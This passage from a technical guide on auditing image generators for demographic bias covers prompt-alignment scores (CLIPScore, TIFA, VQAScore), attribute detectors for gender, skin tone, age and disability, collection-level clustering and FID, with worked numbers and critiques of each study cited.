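The extra scoring takes little time. The invented audit has 6,000 images, and scoring each against seven texts (the template with each of the six terms, plus one shared text) takes 42,000 comparisons. Hessel and colleagues processed about 4,000 a minute on a single consumer graphics card, and at that rate the scoring would take under eleven minutes.

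### Separate questions for the term and the scene

A question-based score replaces the single comparison with a list of checks. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, had the language model GPT-3 break each prompt into elements, such as objects, activities and colours, and write two questions about each element. For the number in "a photo of three dogs", the questions are "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?" Another language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the software discards those on which the two models disagree. A visual question-answering (VQA) model then answers the remaining questions from the image. The score is the share that it gets right:

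TIFA = (1/N) Σ 1[Âᵢ = Aᵢ]

N is the number of questions, Aᵢ is the expected answer to question i, and Âᵢ is the VQA model's answer. The bracket equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they don't, so an image that passes five of six questions scores 0.83. The auditor can also see which question the image failed, which can't be seen from a CLIPScore. The questions seem sound. Hu and colleagues had people check 1,000 that had survived the filter, and they found only 7 unreasonable.

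Cho and colleagues found other problems with this kind of list. Some questions cover two facts ("is there a blue motorcycle?"), and some repeat each other. VQA models may answer that there is no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle is blue. Davidsonian Scene Graph therefore limits each question to one fact and links it to the questions it depends on. If the answer to "is there a motorcycle?" is no, the software skips the question about its colour. In a check of 30 prompts, experts judged that 96.5% of Davidsonian Scene Graph's questions covered a single fact, compared with 78.5% of TIFA's.

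Neither method was designed to compare demographic groups, and for that purpose the auditor should divide the questions in two. For "a photo of a garage where an elderly woman is repairing a bicycle", they could be:

- **Term:** Is there a woman? Is she elderly?
- **Scene:** Is this a garage? Is there a bicycle? Is someone repairing the bicycle?

Suppose images for "a young woman" pass each question 90% of the time. Images for "an elderly woman" pass each scene question 90% of the time but each term question only 60%. The combined scores are 0.90 and (2 × 0.60 + 3 × 0.90) / 5 = 0.78, which suggests that images of elderly women are worse overall. The separate scores show that the generator draws the garage and the repair equally well for both groups but depicts the elderly woman correctly less often.

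Combining the questions also gives some terms more weight than others. "A woman who uses a wheelchair" produces extra questions about the wheelchair, so failures on that term affect the total more than failures on "a young woman" do.

Links between questions can also make the scene score depend on the demographic term. Given the full prompt, a language model may write "is the elderly woman repairing the bicycle?" and make it depend on "is there an elderly woman?" If the VQA model doesn't recognise her as elderly, the software will skip the question about the repair. The auditor can prevent this by writing the scene questions once for each template, with "someone" in place of the term. The VQA model then gets identical questions about every group, which removes the text confound from the scene score, though measurement bias is still possible.

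### VQAScore and general-purpose judges

VQAScore, a measure from 2024, also relies on a VQA model but puts the whole prompt into one question. The score is the probability that the model gives to "yes":

VQAScore = P("yes" | image, "Does this figure show {prompt}?")

CLIP embeds the text and the image separately, and according to Hu and colleagues it is poor at counting and at working out how the parts of a scene relate. A VQA model processes the question and the picture together, so it is more likely to distinguish a woman repairing a bicycle from a woman standing next to one. But the question includes the demographic term, so the text confound remains, and an auditor who uses VQAScore needs the shared text and the cross-scoring as much as with CLIPScore. A single probability also doesn't show which part of the prompt the image fails to match.

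General-purpose vision-language models can also score how well an image matches its prompt. Alsudais gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, an image and a caption and asked it for an alignment score from −1 to 1 that would approximate a cosine similarity. This approach is practical for hosted systems that rewrite prompts, because GPT-4.1 mini could score a whole rewritten prompt at once, while with CLIP Alsudais had to score each sentence separately and then combine the results.

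It is hard to tell from a single overall score which part of the prompt the image failed to match. A 0.7 could mean that the bicycle is missing or that the woman looks too young. An auditor with a capable judge will usually learn more by asking it separately about the demographic term and the scene than by asking for one overall score.

### Comparing the change in image with the change in text

A directional score asks whether the picture changed in the same way as the prompt. Suppose that two prompts have text embeddings c₁ and c₂, and that a matched pair of images has embeddings v₁ and v₂. The score for the pair is

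cos(v₂ − v₁, c₂ − c₁)

and the auditor averages it over many pairs. The subtraction removes whatever the two images have in common, such as the garage, and leaves the effect of the swap. A score near 0 means that the two changes were unrelated, and a negative score means that the image moved the opposite way from the text.

*KG-FairDiff* (2026) reports scores for 400 pairs of images generated with matched seeds by the model Qwen-Image-2512. The first prompt in each pair named a profession, and the second added more diverse and culturally specific details. The average score was 0.071, with 0.099 for engineers and 0.046 for nurses, and some nurse pairs scored below zero. The generator may have followed the new details despite these low scores, because changing a prompt also alters the pose, the lighting and much else that the text doesn't mention, and each of these changes can pull the score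 towards zero. An auditor could judge whether 0.071 is high or low by scoring the same image pairs against an unrelated change of text.

The directional score can't show which of two groups got the worse images. If the auditor swaps the order of the two prompts, both differences change sign and the cosine stays the same, so "a young woman" and "an elderly woman" share a single score. The auditor could instead measure each group's change from a common starting point, such as "someone", but the change in the text would then differ between groups, which brings back the text confound.

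The directional score is most useful for testing whether a term changed the image at all. If changing "young" to "elderly" scores no higher than an unrelated change of text, the new word probably had no effect on the image.

### HEIM and later benchmarks

HEIM, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, was an early large-scale test of this kind. For the gender test, they replaced male words with female ones in captions from the COCO dataset, so that "People staring at a man on a fancy motorcycle" became "People staring at a woman on a fancy motorcycle". For the dialect test, they replaced words with their African American English equivalents where these existed. They scored the images with both CLIPScore and human ratings. At least five people rated each image on a five-point scale, and at least 100 images were rated for each aspect of the benchmark.

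The largest drop mentioned is 0.25 points, for Openjourney in the dialect test. DALL-E mini had the smallest gap in both tests. Human-rated alignment dropped for around half of the models, which could be chance, since about half would drop even if the changes made no difference. When typing errors were added to the captions, scores also dropped for about half of the models, none by more than 0.2 points. These summary figures aren't strong evidence of a gender gap in any of the models.

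The gender test also only changed captions that people had written about men into captions about women, never the reverse. Because both the caption and the image changed, a difference in CLIPScore could come from the text rather than the image.

*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) used Stable Diffusion and four debiased versions of it to generate 17,000 images from 34 prompts that name a group. It reported the CLIP score averaged over all 34 prompts, which can't reveal a gap between groups. Three annotators separately checked whether the person in each of 2,500 images had the gender that the prompt named, which is a test of term adherence. However, the researchers regenerated any image in which the person's gender was unclear or disputed, and some of those images may have been failures that an audit should count.

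In *INFELM*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured term adherence separately from representation bias in nine widely used models. Errors in skin tone were significantly more common than errors in gender. This may be partly because they sorted skin tone into five groups and gender into two, which leaves more ways to get skin tone wrong. Their alignment error covers only the demographic attribute, so an image of the right person in the wrong scene would not count as an error.

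Choi and colleagues avoided the text confound by comparing images of an object "for" some group with images of the same object with no group named. The difference was largest for elderly people (0.302) and women (0.295), and smallest for middle-aged people (0.222) and white people (0.234). This suggests whom the models treat as the default customer, but it doesn't show whether the images fit their prompts.

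### How a stereotype can raise the score

A higher prompt-alignment score isn't always better, as Alsudais's study of 206 nationalities shows. He labelled all 2,060 images by hand for whether anyone wore traditional clothing. For the 824 soccer and jogging images, he also recorded whether anyone was dressed impractically for the sport, and found this in 131 of them. He then scored the images with CLIP, GPT-4.1 mini and ALIGN, a Google model similar to CLIP.

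All three scoring methods gave higher average scores to the images with traditional clothing, although no prompt had asked for it. CLIP's averages, with cosines multiplied by 100, were 33.51 for traditional clothing and 32.83 for the other images. GPT-4.1 mini's were 79.96 and 74.44. Images of people in impractical clothing also scored higher on all three. For people working at a laptop, however, none of the three showed a significant difference.

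Alsudais also scored every image against a short description that named the country, such as "A group of people from [country] jogging", and against the same description without the country. The table gives the gap between the labelled images and the rest, in standard deviations. A positive number means the labelled images scored higher.

| Label and text | CLIP | ALIGN | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
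| Traditional, country named | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Traditional, country removed | 0.22 | −0.34 | −0.14 |
| Impractical, country named | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Impractical, country removed | −0.15 | −0.52 | −0.53 |

ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini score images with traditional or impractical clothing higher than other images when the text names a country, but lower when the country is removed. For example, an image of people jogging in robes is a poor match for "A group of people jogging" but a good match once a country is added. CLIP still scores traditional clothing higher without the country, and its small reversal for impractical clothing isn't statistically significant.

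Stereotyped images probably score higher because nationality is usually not visible in a picture. A jogger in shorts could be from anywhere, but traditional clothing is a visible detail that corresponds to the country's name, which makes the demographic term easier to detect. Web captions that name the country probably accompany pictures of such clothing quite often, and models trained on those captions will have learned the association.

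The study doesn't fully isolate this effect, because the two sets of images come from different countries. In the Middle East and North Africa, 70.4% of the images showed traditional clothing, compared with 28.4% overall. If CLIP gives high scores to prompts that name those countries whatever the picture shows, the images with traditional clothing will score higher for that reason too. Removing the country from the text eliminates this problem, but the difference between the rows of the table still mixes the two effects. A cleaner test would generate many images for the same country and activity, and compare those with and without traditional clothing against the same text, but Alsudais had only one image for each combination of country, activity and generator.

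The score can rank groups in the wrong order. Suppose a generator shows joggers from one country in formal robes and joggers from another in running clothes. When each image is scored against its own prompt, which names the country, the images with robes may score higher, and the auditor would report that the generator serves that country better. If one group's images score higher than another group's when the text names the group but lower when it doesn't, the auditor should check the clothes, props and setting before crediting the generator for the higher score.

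## Detecting what was drawn and which details changed

An alignment score can go up because a jogger is wearing robes, so an auditor also needs to know what each picture contains. Attribute detectors can identify this for thousands of images, and an auditor can use them for two purposes.

An auditor can use a detector to check term adherence and to find differences the prompt didn't request. To check term adherence, the auditor compares the detector's output with the prompt and counts the failures for each group. If the prompt named an elderly woman, the detector should find an elderly woman. Unrequested differences have no right answer to check against, so if the prompt doesn't mention clothes, the auditor can only compare how often a cardigan appears in each group's images.

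Suppose that in the invented audit a detector finds someone over 60 in 700 of the 1,000 images for "an elderly woman". It also finds a cardigan in 400 of those 1,000 images, compared with 50 of the images for "a young woman". The 300 images without an older person are failures, unless the detector is wrong about them. The 35-point gap in cardigans is only a difference in content. Adding the two results would give a number with no clear meaning.

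### Questions about gender and clothing

Cho, Zala and Bansal, in *DALL-EVAL*, used detectors to study gender, skin tone and clothing. Their template was "G who works as a/an P", where G was "a man", "a woman" or "a person" and P was one of 83 professions. This gave 249 prompts, and they added three with no profession, for a total of 252. Each model generated nine images per prompt, or 2,268 images. They tested minDALL-E, Karlo and Stable Diffusion 1.4, and left out a fourth model because its images were too distorted to interpret.

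The detector was BLIP-2, a visual question-answering model. To find the gender, the researchers asked it "the person looks like a male or a female?", a wording they chose after trying several. For clothing and similar attributes, they asked "Is the person wearing A?" about each of 15 items, such as a suit or jeans. BLIP-2 identified gender correctly 82% of the time on Adience, a set of labelled face photographs, compared with 66% for CLIP. On the attributes, BLIP-2 was 92% accurate and CLIP 79%.

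An accuracy of 82% is low for checking term adherence. If BLIP-2 were equally inaccurate on generated images, a generator that always drew the requested gender would appear to fail almost one time in five. Adience contains everyday snapshots, including pictures of small children, so clear portraits of adults are probably easier to classify.

The table shows how often BLIP-2 reported each of four garments. The first figure in each cell is for prompts with "a woman" and the second is for "a man".

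| Garment | minDALL-E | Karlo | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit | 12% / 39% | 16% / 27% | 19% / 35% |
| Jacket | 11% / 29% | 2% / 17% | 7% / 26% |
| Tie | 2% / 23% | 0% / 18% | 0% / 20% |
| Skirt | 10% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 7% / 0% |

Given the same professions, all three models put men in suits more often than women. This is a difference in content rather than rendering quality, since a picture of a female accountant in a blouse can be just as sharp and faithful to its prompt as one of a male accountant in a suit. The models date from 2021 and 2022, so the figures are not evidence about current generators.

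The answers also depend on how the question is worded. A suit normally includes a jacket, but BLIP-2 detected suits in 19% of Stable Diffusion's images of women and jackets in only 7%. It may have treated "jacket" as outdoor wear. Formal clothes for women often don't include a suit, so an auditor who wants to know whether women appear less formally dressed should ask that directly and check a sample of the answers by eye.

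For the distribution of genders, Cho and colleagues used the mean absolute deviation:

MAD = (1/N) Σ |pᵢ − p̄|

N is the number of categories, pᵢ is the share of images in category i, and p̄ is the share each category would have in an even split. If nine images of a nurse show one man and eight women, the shares are 0.11 and 0.89. Both differ from 0.5 by 0.39, so the MAD is 0.39. With two categories, the MAD ranges from 0 to 0.5. Stable Diffusion scored 0.362, Karlo 0.355 and minDALL-E 0.198.

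The gender scores come from the prompts that said "a person", so they measure representation bias. An auditor could apply the same formula to details in the images for a named group, such as the colour of the clothes, but small samples push the score up. Nine images can't split evenly between two genders, and a generator that picked each person's gender by a fair coin toss would score about 0.14 on average if the auditor calculated the MAD for each profession and then took the mean. Cho and colleagues seem to have used this method, because pooling all the professions would give Stable Diffusion a score of only about 0.21. So minDALL-E is closer to unbiased than its score of 0.198 suggests.

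### From a face to a skin tone

Checking whether an image shows the ethnicity named in the prompt is harder, because ethnicity isn't a visual property. Many researchers measure skin tone instead, but it is an imperfect substitute, since people of the same ethnicity have a wide range of skin tones.

The colour of a pixel depends on the lighting as well as the skin. Cho and colleagues dealt with this in four steps:

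1. A model called FAN finds the facial landmarks, such as the eyes and mouth.
2. A model called TRUST estimates the lighting and the face's albedo, which is the colour of the skin with the effect of the lighting removed.
3. The software converts the albedo to a colour space with three values: L* for lightness, a* for green to red, and b* for blue to yellow. It uses two of these to calculate the individual typology angle (ITA).
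4. It matches the result to the nearest of the ten tones on the Monk Skin Tone scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

The angle is

ITA = (180/π) × arctan((L* − 50) / b*)

Lighter skin gives a higher angle. A face with L* = 65 and b* = 15 has an angle of 45°, while a face with L* = 40 and the same b* has an angle of about −34°.

All three models averaged between 5.1 and 5.2 on the Monk scale, and their MAD scores for skin tone were all about 0.17. With ten categories the MAD can't exceed 0.18, so the skin tones were almost as concentrated as possible, even though the scores were lower than Stable Diffusion's 0.362 for gender. Cho and colleagues concluded that the models had marginalised very light and very dark skin.

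The concentration could also come partly from the measurement. Jin and colleagues point out that Monk tones 5 and 6 occupy most of the colour space when software matches colours by distance in red, green and blue, so it tends to assign faces to 5 or 6 whatever their real tone. They count DALL-Eval among the methods with this problem, but it matches colours by angle rather than distance, so the criticism may not fully apply.

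If a skin-tone pipeline labelled most images for both "a white woman" and "a Black woman" as 5 or 6, a generator that followed both prompts perfectly would appear to ignore the swapped term. Before using the pipeline, an auditor should test it on photographs of people whose skin tones span the whole scale.

For INFELM, Jin and colleagues trained a skin-tone classifier that uses the 15 dominant colours in the facial region and features of the face itself. They learned those features from synthetic faces in six broad groups by geographic origin, with 2,000 training images per group. On a private set of synthetic faces, the classifier's precision was 90%, counting any answer within one step on the Monk scale as correct. The simpler method from HEIM, which averages the skin pixels and picks the nearest tone, scored 36%. This comparison favours INFELM because its classifier was trained on 9,345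 images from the same set. On a public dataset with three skin-tone classes, INFELM scored 87% and HEIM's method scored 71%.

Judging skin colour from the shape of a face is also risky in an audit of ethnicity terms. If the generator draws a Black woman with much lighter skin than the user expected, the classifier might still label her skin as dark because of her other features, and the auditor would miss the error the audit was meant to find.

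Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025), in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, measured skin tone by lightness L*, kept as a continuous number, and a hue angle that runs from red to yellow, instead of using the Monk scale or ITA. They object that ITA was designed mainly for Caucasian skin, and that fixed scales are often unreliable or represent dark skin poorly. The ITA formula leaves out the red–green value a*, so two faces can have the same ITA but visibly different hues.

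They asked for a "neutral background, daylight" in every prompt instead of estimating the lighting. This is simpler, but it assumes that the generator follows the instruction equally well for every group.

They measured variety in skin tone with ΔE, a number for how different two colours look to people. Differences below 5 between facial skin tones are hard to see. For seven ethnicity terms, the average difference between an image and its prompt's mean skin tone was 7.18 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5.04 in the later Stable Diffusion XL. A user who asks Stable Diffusion XL for several people of one ethnicity will therefore often get nearly the same skin tone each time. But naming an ethnicity doesn't seem to cause this similarity, since the average for "a person" fell even more, from 7.98 to 4.79.

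Average skin lightness for the prompt about a Black or African American person also fell, from 45.88 in version 2.1 to 32.68 in XL, while the average over all the prompts fell only from 59.56 to 57.49. A check for "dark skin" would count this as better term adherence. Wilson and colleagues see it as stronger stereotyping, because dark skin is only part of the range found among Black people. An auditor should therefore report the spread of skin tones as well as the share of images that pass the check.

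### How often the named attribute appears

Jin and colleagues measured term adherence for INFELM with prompts such as "a female lawyer", "a black CEO" and "an Asian firefighter". They generated 100 images per prompt with each model. The error is the share of images whose classifier label doesn't match the prompt.

The average error was 0.029 for gender and 0.668 for skin tone. For gender, the errors ranged from 0.002 for SDXL Lightning to 0.068 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. For skin tone, they ranged from 0.486 for DALL-E 3 to 0.748 for RealisticVision 6.0.

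The larger number of skin-tone groups doesn't explain the whole difference in error rates. Random labels would be wrong 80% of the time with five equally common groups and 50% of the time with two. The average skin-tone error is more than four fifths of the random rate for five groups, while the average gender error is about 6% of the random rate for two.

Some of the skin-tone errors may come from the scoring rather than the image models. Scoring "an Asian firefighter" requires choosing which skin-tone group counts as correct for "Asian". INFELM's groups are light, yellow, tan, brown and dark, with two Monk tones in each. Asian people can fall into any of them, so some accurate pictures will count as failures whichever group is chosen. For ethnicity terms, the 0.668 is therefore better evidence of a poor match between the words and the skin-tone groups than of how often the models drew the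 wrong person.

Many of the mismatches were also small. SDXL Lightning had a skin-tone error of 0.628 but the lowest squared error of the nine models. Jin and colleagues take this to mean that its tones were generally close to the requested ones.

The gender errors are small enough for the classifier's own mistakes to matter. Its reported precision is above 95%, which still allows an error rate larger than the 2.9% average. A model that scores 0.03 may not be any worse than one that scores 0.01. (The section "Testing the measuring models for demographic bias" explains how to correct for detector errors.)

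These averages also combine all the groups, so a gender error of 0.03 could mean 3% for both men and women, or 0% for men and 6% for women. The auditor needs the rate for each term, and should also record what appeared in place of the named person. In the invented audit, the results for 1,000 images per term might be:

| Prompt | Woman, under 60 | Woman, over 60 | Man | Unclear or no person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
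| "a young woman" | 960 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| "an elderly woman" | 255 | 700 | 15 | 30 |

Here the generator draws women equally reliably for both prompts, but it often makes the elderly woman too young. The "unclear" column matters because an auditor who discards those images may be discarding the worst ones. For example, the software used by Wilson and colleagues left out any image in which skin took up less than 10% of the picture. That was sensible for measuring skin tone, but it might remove images in which a person's face was smeared or hidden. It might also remove more images of one group, such as wheelchair users if the generator tends to show them full-length.

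### Objects and actions

DALL-Eval also tested whether models could draw the right objects in the right number and place. The prompts named no demographic group, but the results are useful for anyone who plans to check scenes automatically. The object detector, DETR, was 98% accurate on computer-rendered test scenes, but it often disagreed with a human expert on images from the generators. The expert judged 50 images per skill from each model. When Stable Diffusion had to place two objects correctly, the expert passed 16% of the images and DETR passed 4%. When minDALL-E had to draw the right number of objects, the expert passed 64% and DETR passed 54%.

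A detector that is accurate on clean test images may be less accurate on generated ones, where a bicycle may be missing half a wheel. An auditor should have people check the detector's results on a sample of the audit's own images, with enough from each group to measure its accuracy for that group.

A detector also finds only objects that belong to its set of categories. COCO, the photo dataset on which DETR was first trained, labels chairs and bicycles but not wheelchairs. A detector limited to COCO's categories might report a wheelchair as a chair or a bicycle, or miss it. A question-answering model is more flexible, but the auditor has to ask about relationships as well as objects. The model would answer yes to "Is there a wheelchair?" even if the wheelchair were empty and the woman were standing next to it, so the auditor should also ask whether she is sitting in it and whether she is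 the one repairing the bicycle.

### Comparing collections without labelling people

Some researchers object to using a detector to classify the gender or ethnicity of people in generated images. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues argue that these people are fictional and so have no gender or ethnicity of their own, only features that viewers interpret as signs of either. They compared whole collections of images instead of classifying the person in each one.

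Their prompts followed the pattern "Photo portrait of a [ethnicity] [gender] at work". The gender was "man", "woman", "non-binary person" or "person". There were 17 options for ethnicity, including synonyms such as "Black" and "African-American". They generated ten images for each of the 68 prompts with each of three systems, Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2, for a total of 2,040 images.

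They then used BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2, to turn each image into an embedding. They gave it the image and the question "What word best describes this person's appearance?", and averaged the embeddings it produced for the question's words. This made the embedding depend mostly on the person. A clustering algorithm then sorted the 2,040 embeddings into 24 groups of similar images.

The algorithm grouped the images into clusters without using their prompts, and Luccioni and colleagues then examined the prompts behind each cluster. In one cluster, the most common gender words in the prompts were "woman" and "non-binary", and the most common ethnicity words were "Black", "African-American" and "Multiracial". The clusters can therefore reflect combinations of gender and ethnicity, which separate detectors for each would miss.

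The researchers mainly used the clusters to sort a second set of images, generated from prompts that named 146 professions but no demographic group. About 40.1% of these images fell into a single cluster, whose original prompts had mostly described white men or people of unspecified gender. This result concerns representation bias, but the first set of images is the useful one for studying swapped prompts because its prompts named the groups.

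They also had one model caption the profession images and another answer the question about appearance. The prompts named no gender, but about 98% of the captions contained a gendered word such as "man" or "woman", and none contained "non-binary". With a captioning model that never writes "non-binary", term adherence for "a non-binary person" would be zero whatever the picture looked like. In any case, a picture can't show that someone is non-binary.

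The descriptions also suggest that distinctive clothing makes a person easier to recognise. Fewer than 0.5% of the captions included the profession in the prompt, but for police officers 81% did, which Luccioni and colleagues attribute partly to their uniforms. If detectors rely on such signs, generators that draw people in costume will score higher, much as traditional clothing raised alignment scores.

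Comparing collections of images avoids forcing each one into a category such as "male" or "Asian", and it can reveal differences that nobody thought to look for. But it can't show which group has the better images. Two sets of images can fall into different clusters because the generator correctly drew different people for different prompts. A cluster could also form around smeared faces, and the algorithm would treat it like any other cluster. If two groups share a cluster, the generator may have ignored the demographic term, or the people may look alike.

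An auditor can still use clusters to decide which images to look at first. Luccioni and colleagues built browsing tools for this, including one that finds images with similar shapes and textures. They recommend such tools for spotting stereotypes and give the many Native American headdresses as an example. An auditor looking for changes in the setting could mask the person before calculating the embeddings, so that the clusters depend on the garage rather than the person.

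### Letting the images suggest what to measure

Choi and colleagues analysed their 8,000 images of objects "for" some group with SODA, a method in which a vision-language model helps choose which attributes to label. For each of the five generators and eight types of object, they showed GPT-4o 20 sample images without revealing which group each was for. GPT-4o proposed four attributes that distinguished the images, such as the body type and headlight design of a car. The researchers added four more: the object's colour, the background colour, whether the object had text on it, and whether the background did. GPT-4o then labelled every image.

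To compare the results with those for a plain prompt such as "car", they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are two distributions and M is the average of the two, it is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Suppose the plain prompt gives 15 sedans and 5 hatchbacks, and "car for women" gives 5 sedans and 15 hatchbacks. The average of the two distributions is an even split, and the divergence is 0.19. SODA's base-to-group score is the mean divergence over all the attributes.

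Scores for small sets of images also need a baseline here, because two sets of 20 images from the same generator and prompt will differ by chance. For an attribute with five equally likely values, the divergence between two such sets would average about 0.07. The group averages in SODA were all above 0.2. Choi and colleagues also ran permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels to see how large a gap chance produces. Of the 360 combinations of model, object and group, 74.7% were significant at p < 0.01, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

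The same divergence can compare two groups directly, which suits swapped prompts better. The divergence between men and women was 1.000, the maximum, for car body type and 0.730 for colour across all the objects.

A separate score measures how repetitive one group's images are:

concentration = 1 − H / H_max

H is the entropy of the attribute's values, and H_max is what the entropy would be if all the values were equally common. The score is 1 when all 20 images have the same value, which happened in 852 (26.6%) of Choi and colleagues' cases. There were only 400 combinations of model, object and prompt, so the percentage must count each of the eight attributes separately.

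Low concentration can be a sign that a model isn't following the prompt. Imagen 4 and Stable Diffusion XL had the most varied images of the five models, partly because they broke the instruction to show one product and no people in 22.2% and 56.4% of their images, respectively. An auditor should therefore check prompt alignment before praising a model for variety.

A smaller gap between groups can also be misleading. When the researchers added "avoiding stereotypical styles" to the prompts for cars and sofas, the divergence between groups fell by an average of 30.9% across three models. With GPT Image-1, the gap closed because both groups got less variety. Concentration rose by 9.9%, and the cars for men and women converged on nearly the same design.

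SODA's list of attributes also missed some of the strangest results, which Choi and colleagues found by looking through all the images. GPT Image-1 wrote "Toaster for Elderly" on a toaster. Qwen-Image put aged faces on cups. Imagen 4 and Flux 2 Pro drew menstrual cups when prompted for a "cup for women". A detector that checks whether an image shows an elderly person might mistakenly count a face printed on a cup.

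An audit of images of people could use the same procedure, using the model to compare details such as tools, tidiness or light. The auditor should choose the attributes from one set of seeds and measure them on another. Otherwise, a chance difference in the sample could both put an attribute on the list and inflate its measured gap.

### Apparent age

Age detectors estimate apparent age, not actual age, usually as a number or a band such as "over 60". If the prompt includes a number, the auditor can compare it with the estimate. If the prompt uses "elderly", the auditor has to choose a cut-off, which can change the result. For example, if 85% of the women look over 60 but only 62% look over 70, term adherence is good with a cut-off of 60 and poor with a cut-off of 70. The auditor should fix the cut-off before seeing the images and also report the result for at least one other cut-off.

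The apparent age can also change when the prompt swaps a term other than age. Castleman and Korolova (2025), in *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, tested this with prompts for a Black or a white girl aged 10, 14 or 18. They generated 360 images with each of four models and collected six age estimates per image from a pool of 192 people. They had also tried CLIP scores and a language model as judge, but found that neither described the images faithfully.

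The table shows how many years older the Black girls looked than the white girls, on average. A negative number means the Black girls looked younger.

| Age in the prompt | Meta's model | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Playground v2.5 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | −1.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 14 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 0.8 | −2.7 |
| 18 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |

For 18-year-olds, the gap was statistically significant in three of the four models. Results for younger girls were mixed, and Stable Diffusion's 10-year-old Black girls looked significantly younger. None of the differences for FLUX.1-dev was significant, including the 2.7-year gap. The study shows that changing the race in a prompt can change how old the person looks even when the prompt specifies an age, but it doesn't show that image models in general make Black girls look older.

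The gap alone isn't enough to tell which group's images were closer to the requested age. If the Black girls looked 20 and the white girls looked 18, the images of Black girls were less accurate, but if they looked 18 and 16, the images of white girls were. Human raters can also introduce a gap. Castleman and Korolova cite research in which people overestimated the ages of Black children, and they acknowledge that this tendency may have affected the ratings.

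Age estimates can also mix term adherence with rendering fidelity. If a generator smooths away the wrinkles on an elderly woman's face, a detector may underestimate her age. The auditor would then count a failure to follow the prompt when the visible fault was lost detail. Looking at a sample of the failures is the easiest way to tell how often this happens.

### Disabilities that a picture can and cannot show

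Wilson and colleagues studied 93 socially stigmatized identities, including old age and 11 disability terms. They generated 50 images for each identity with three versions of Stable Diffusion, using the template "a full color, front-facing photo of a person who..." followed by the identity.

A single test of term adherence won't work because the disability terms differ in how visible they are in a photograph. A photograph can show that someone uses a wheelchair or currently has psoriasis, and it might suggest blindness or difficulty walking. It can't show that someone is autistic, deaf or infertile, or has a speech disability, unless the generator adds a sign such as a hearing aid. Two of the 11 terms described conditions in remission, so an accurate picture may show no sign of them.

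For most of these terms, a detector result of "no disability visible" isn't a failure. The auditor should mark term adherence as not applicable and measure the rest of the picture. If the prompt is "a deaf woman repairing a bicycle", the auditor can still check whether the woman, the bicycle and the repair are drawn correctly and whether her face has artifacts. Comparing the results with images for "a tall woman repairing a bicycle" would show whether naming the disability made any of these worse.

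Wilson and colleagues measured only skin tone. Average lightness was slightly higher for the disability prompts than for "a person" in all three versions: 69.7 against 66.8 in version 1.5, 62.0 against 58.1 in version 2.1, and 61.0 against 58.3 in XL. The skin tones were also less varied in XL, with an average ΔE of 4.09 compared with 4.79. These differences are small, and the baseline was a single prompt with 50 images per model, but they are worth checking in other generators because none of the disability terms specifies skin tone.

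Across all 93 identities, 64.8% of the images from XL differed less from their prompt's average skin tone than images of "a person" typically did. (The paper's abstract gives 60.29%, but its results section reports that figure for version 2.1.)

Even when a disability is visible, the detector identifies only the sign it is asked about, such as a wheelchair or a white cane. Small signs such as hearing aids are easy to miss in a full-length picture.

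Given a broad prompt such as "a disabled woman", a generator could put a wheelchair in every image and still get a perfect score from a detector that checks for any sign of disability. The concentration score from SODA can reveal this lack of variety. Suppose the auditor sorts the images into five categories: wheelchair, cane, artificial limb, hearing aid and no visible sign. If 90% show a wheelchair and the rest are split evenly among the other four categories, the concentration is 0.71, compared with 0 for an even mix of all five.

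Zero isn't the right target either, since the five categories aren't equally common among disabled people and the user may expect to see some sign of disability. If the generator adds a wheelchair to every image for "a disabled woman" but shows no visible sign of disability in some images for "a woman with an invisible disability", it can at least respond to the difference between the prompts. Images that still show a wheelchair contradict the second prompt, and the auditor can count them as failures of term adherence. Disabled raters should judge how many wheelchairs are too many for the broad prompt.

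## Measuring realism, sharpness and visible defects

An image can correctly show an elderly woman repairing a bicycle in a garage but give her six fingers on one hand. Alignment scores and attribute detectors mostly miss such faults, so an auditor needs separate measures of rendering quality. Some measures compare a whole set of images with real photographs, some score each image, and others detect particular artifacts.

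### Distance from real photographs

The most common measure of realism is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image classifier called Inception V3 turns each picture into a list of 2,048 numbers. The software then calculates the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of those lists (the matrix records how much the numbers vary, separately and together). It does this once for the real photographs, r, and once for the generated images, g:

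FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower scores are better, and a score of 0 means the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

The same FID score can result from unrealistic images or from repetitive ones. If each image were represented by a single number, the formula would reduce to (μᵣ − μ_g)² + (σᵣ − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the real photographs have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, a generator with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 3 scores 4. A generator with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 also scores 4, although its images cluster in the middle of the real range and may look realistic.

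This affects the gender comparison by Naik and Nushi, who used FID to compare 250 generated images for each gendered prompt with photographs from Bing. DALL-E 2's images had better FID scores for the gender that the model already favoured in an occupation, such as men for CEOs and roofers and women for nurses and childcare workers. Naik and Nushi suspected a lack of variety, but failures of term adherence could also explain part of the gap. If Stable Diffusion draws a woman for "a male administrative assistant", the image will probably be further from photographs of men, however realistic it is. They also kept only images where software had detected a person, which may have removed some of the worst ones. A worse FID for the less common gender therefore doesn't show that its images had more artifacts.

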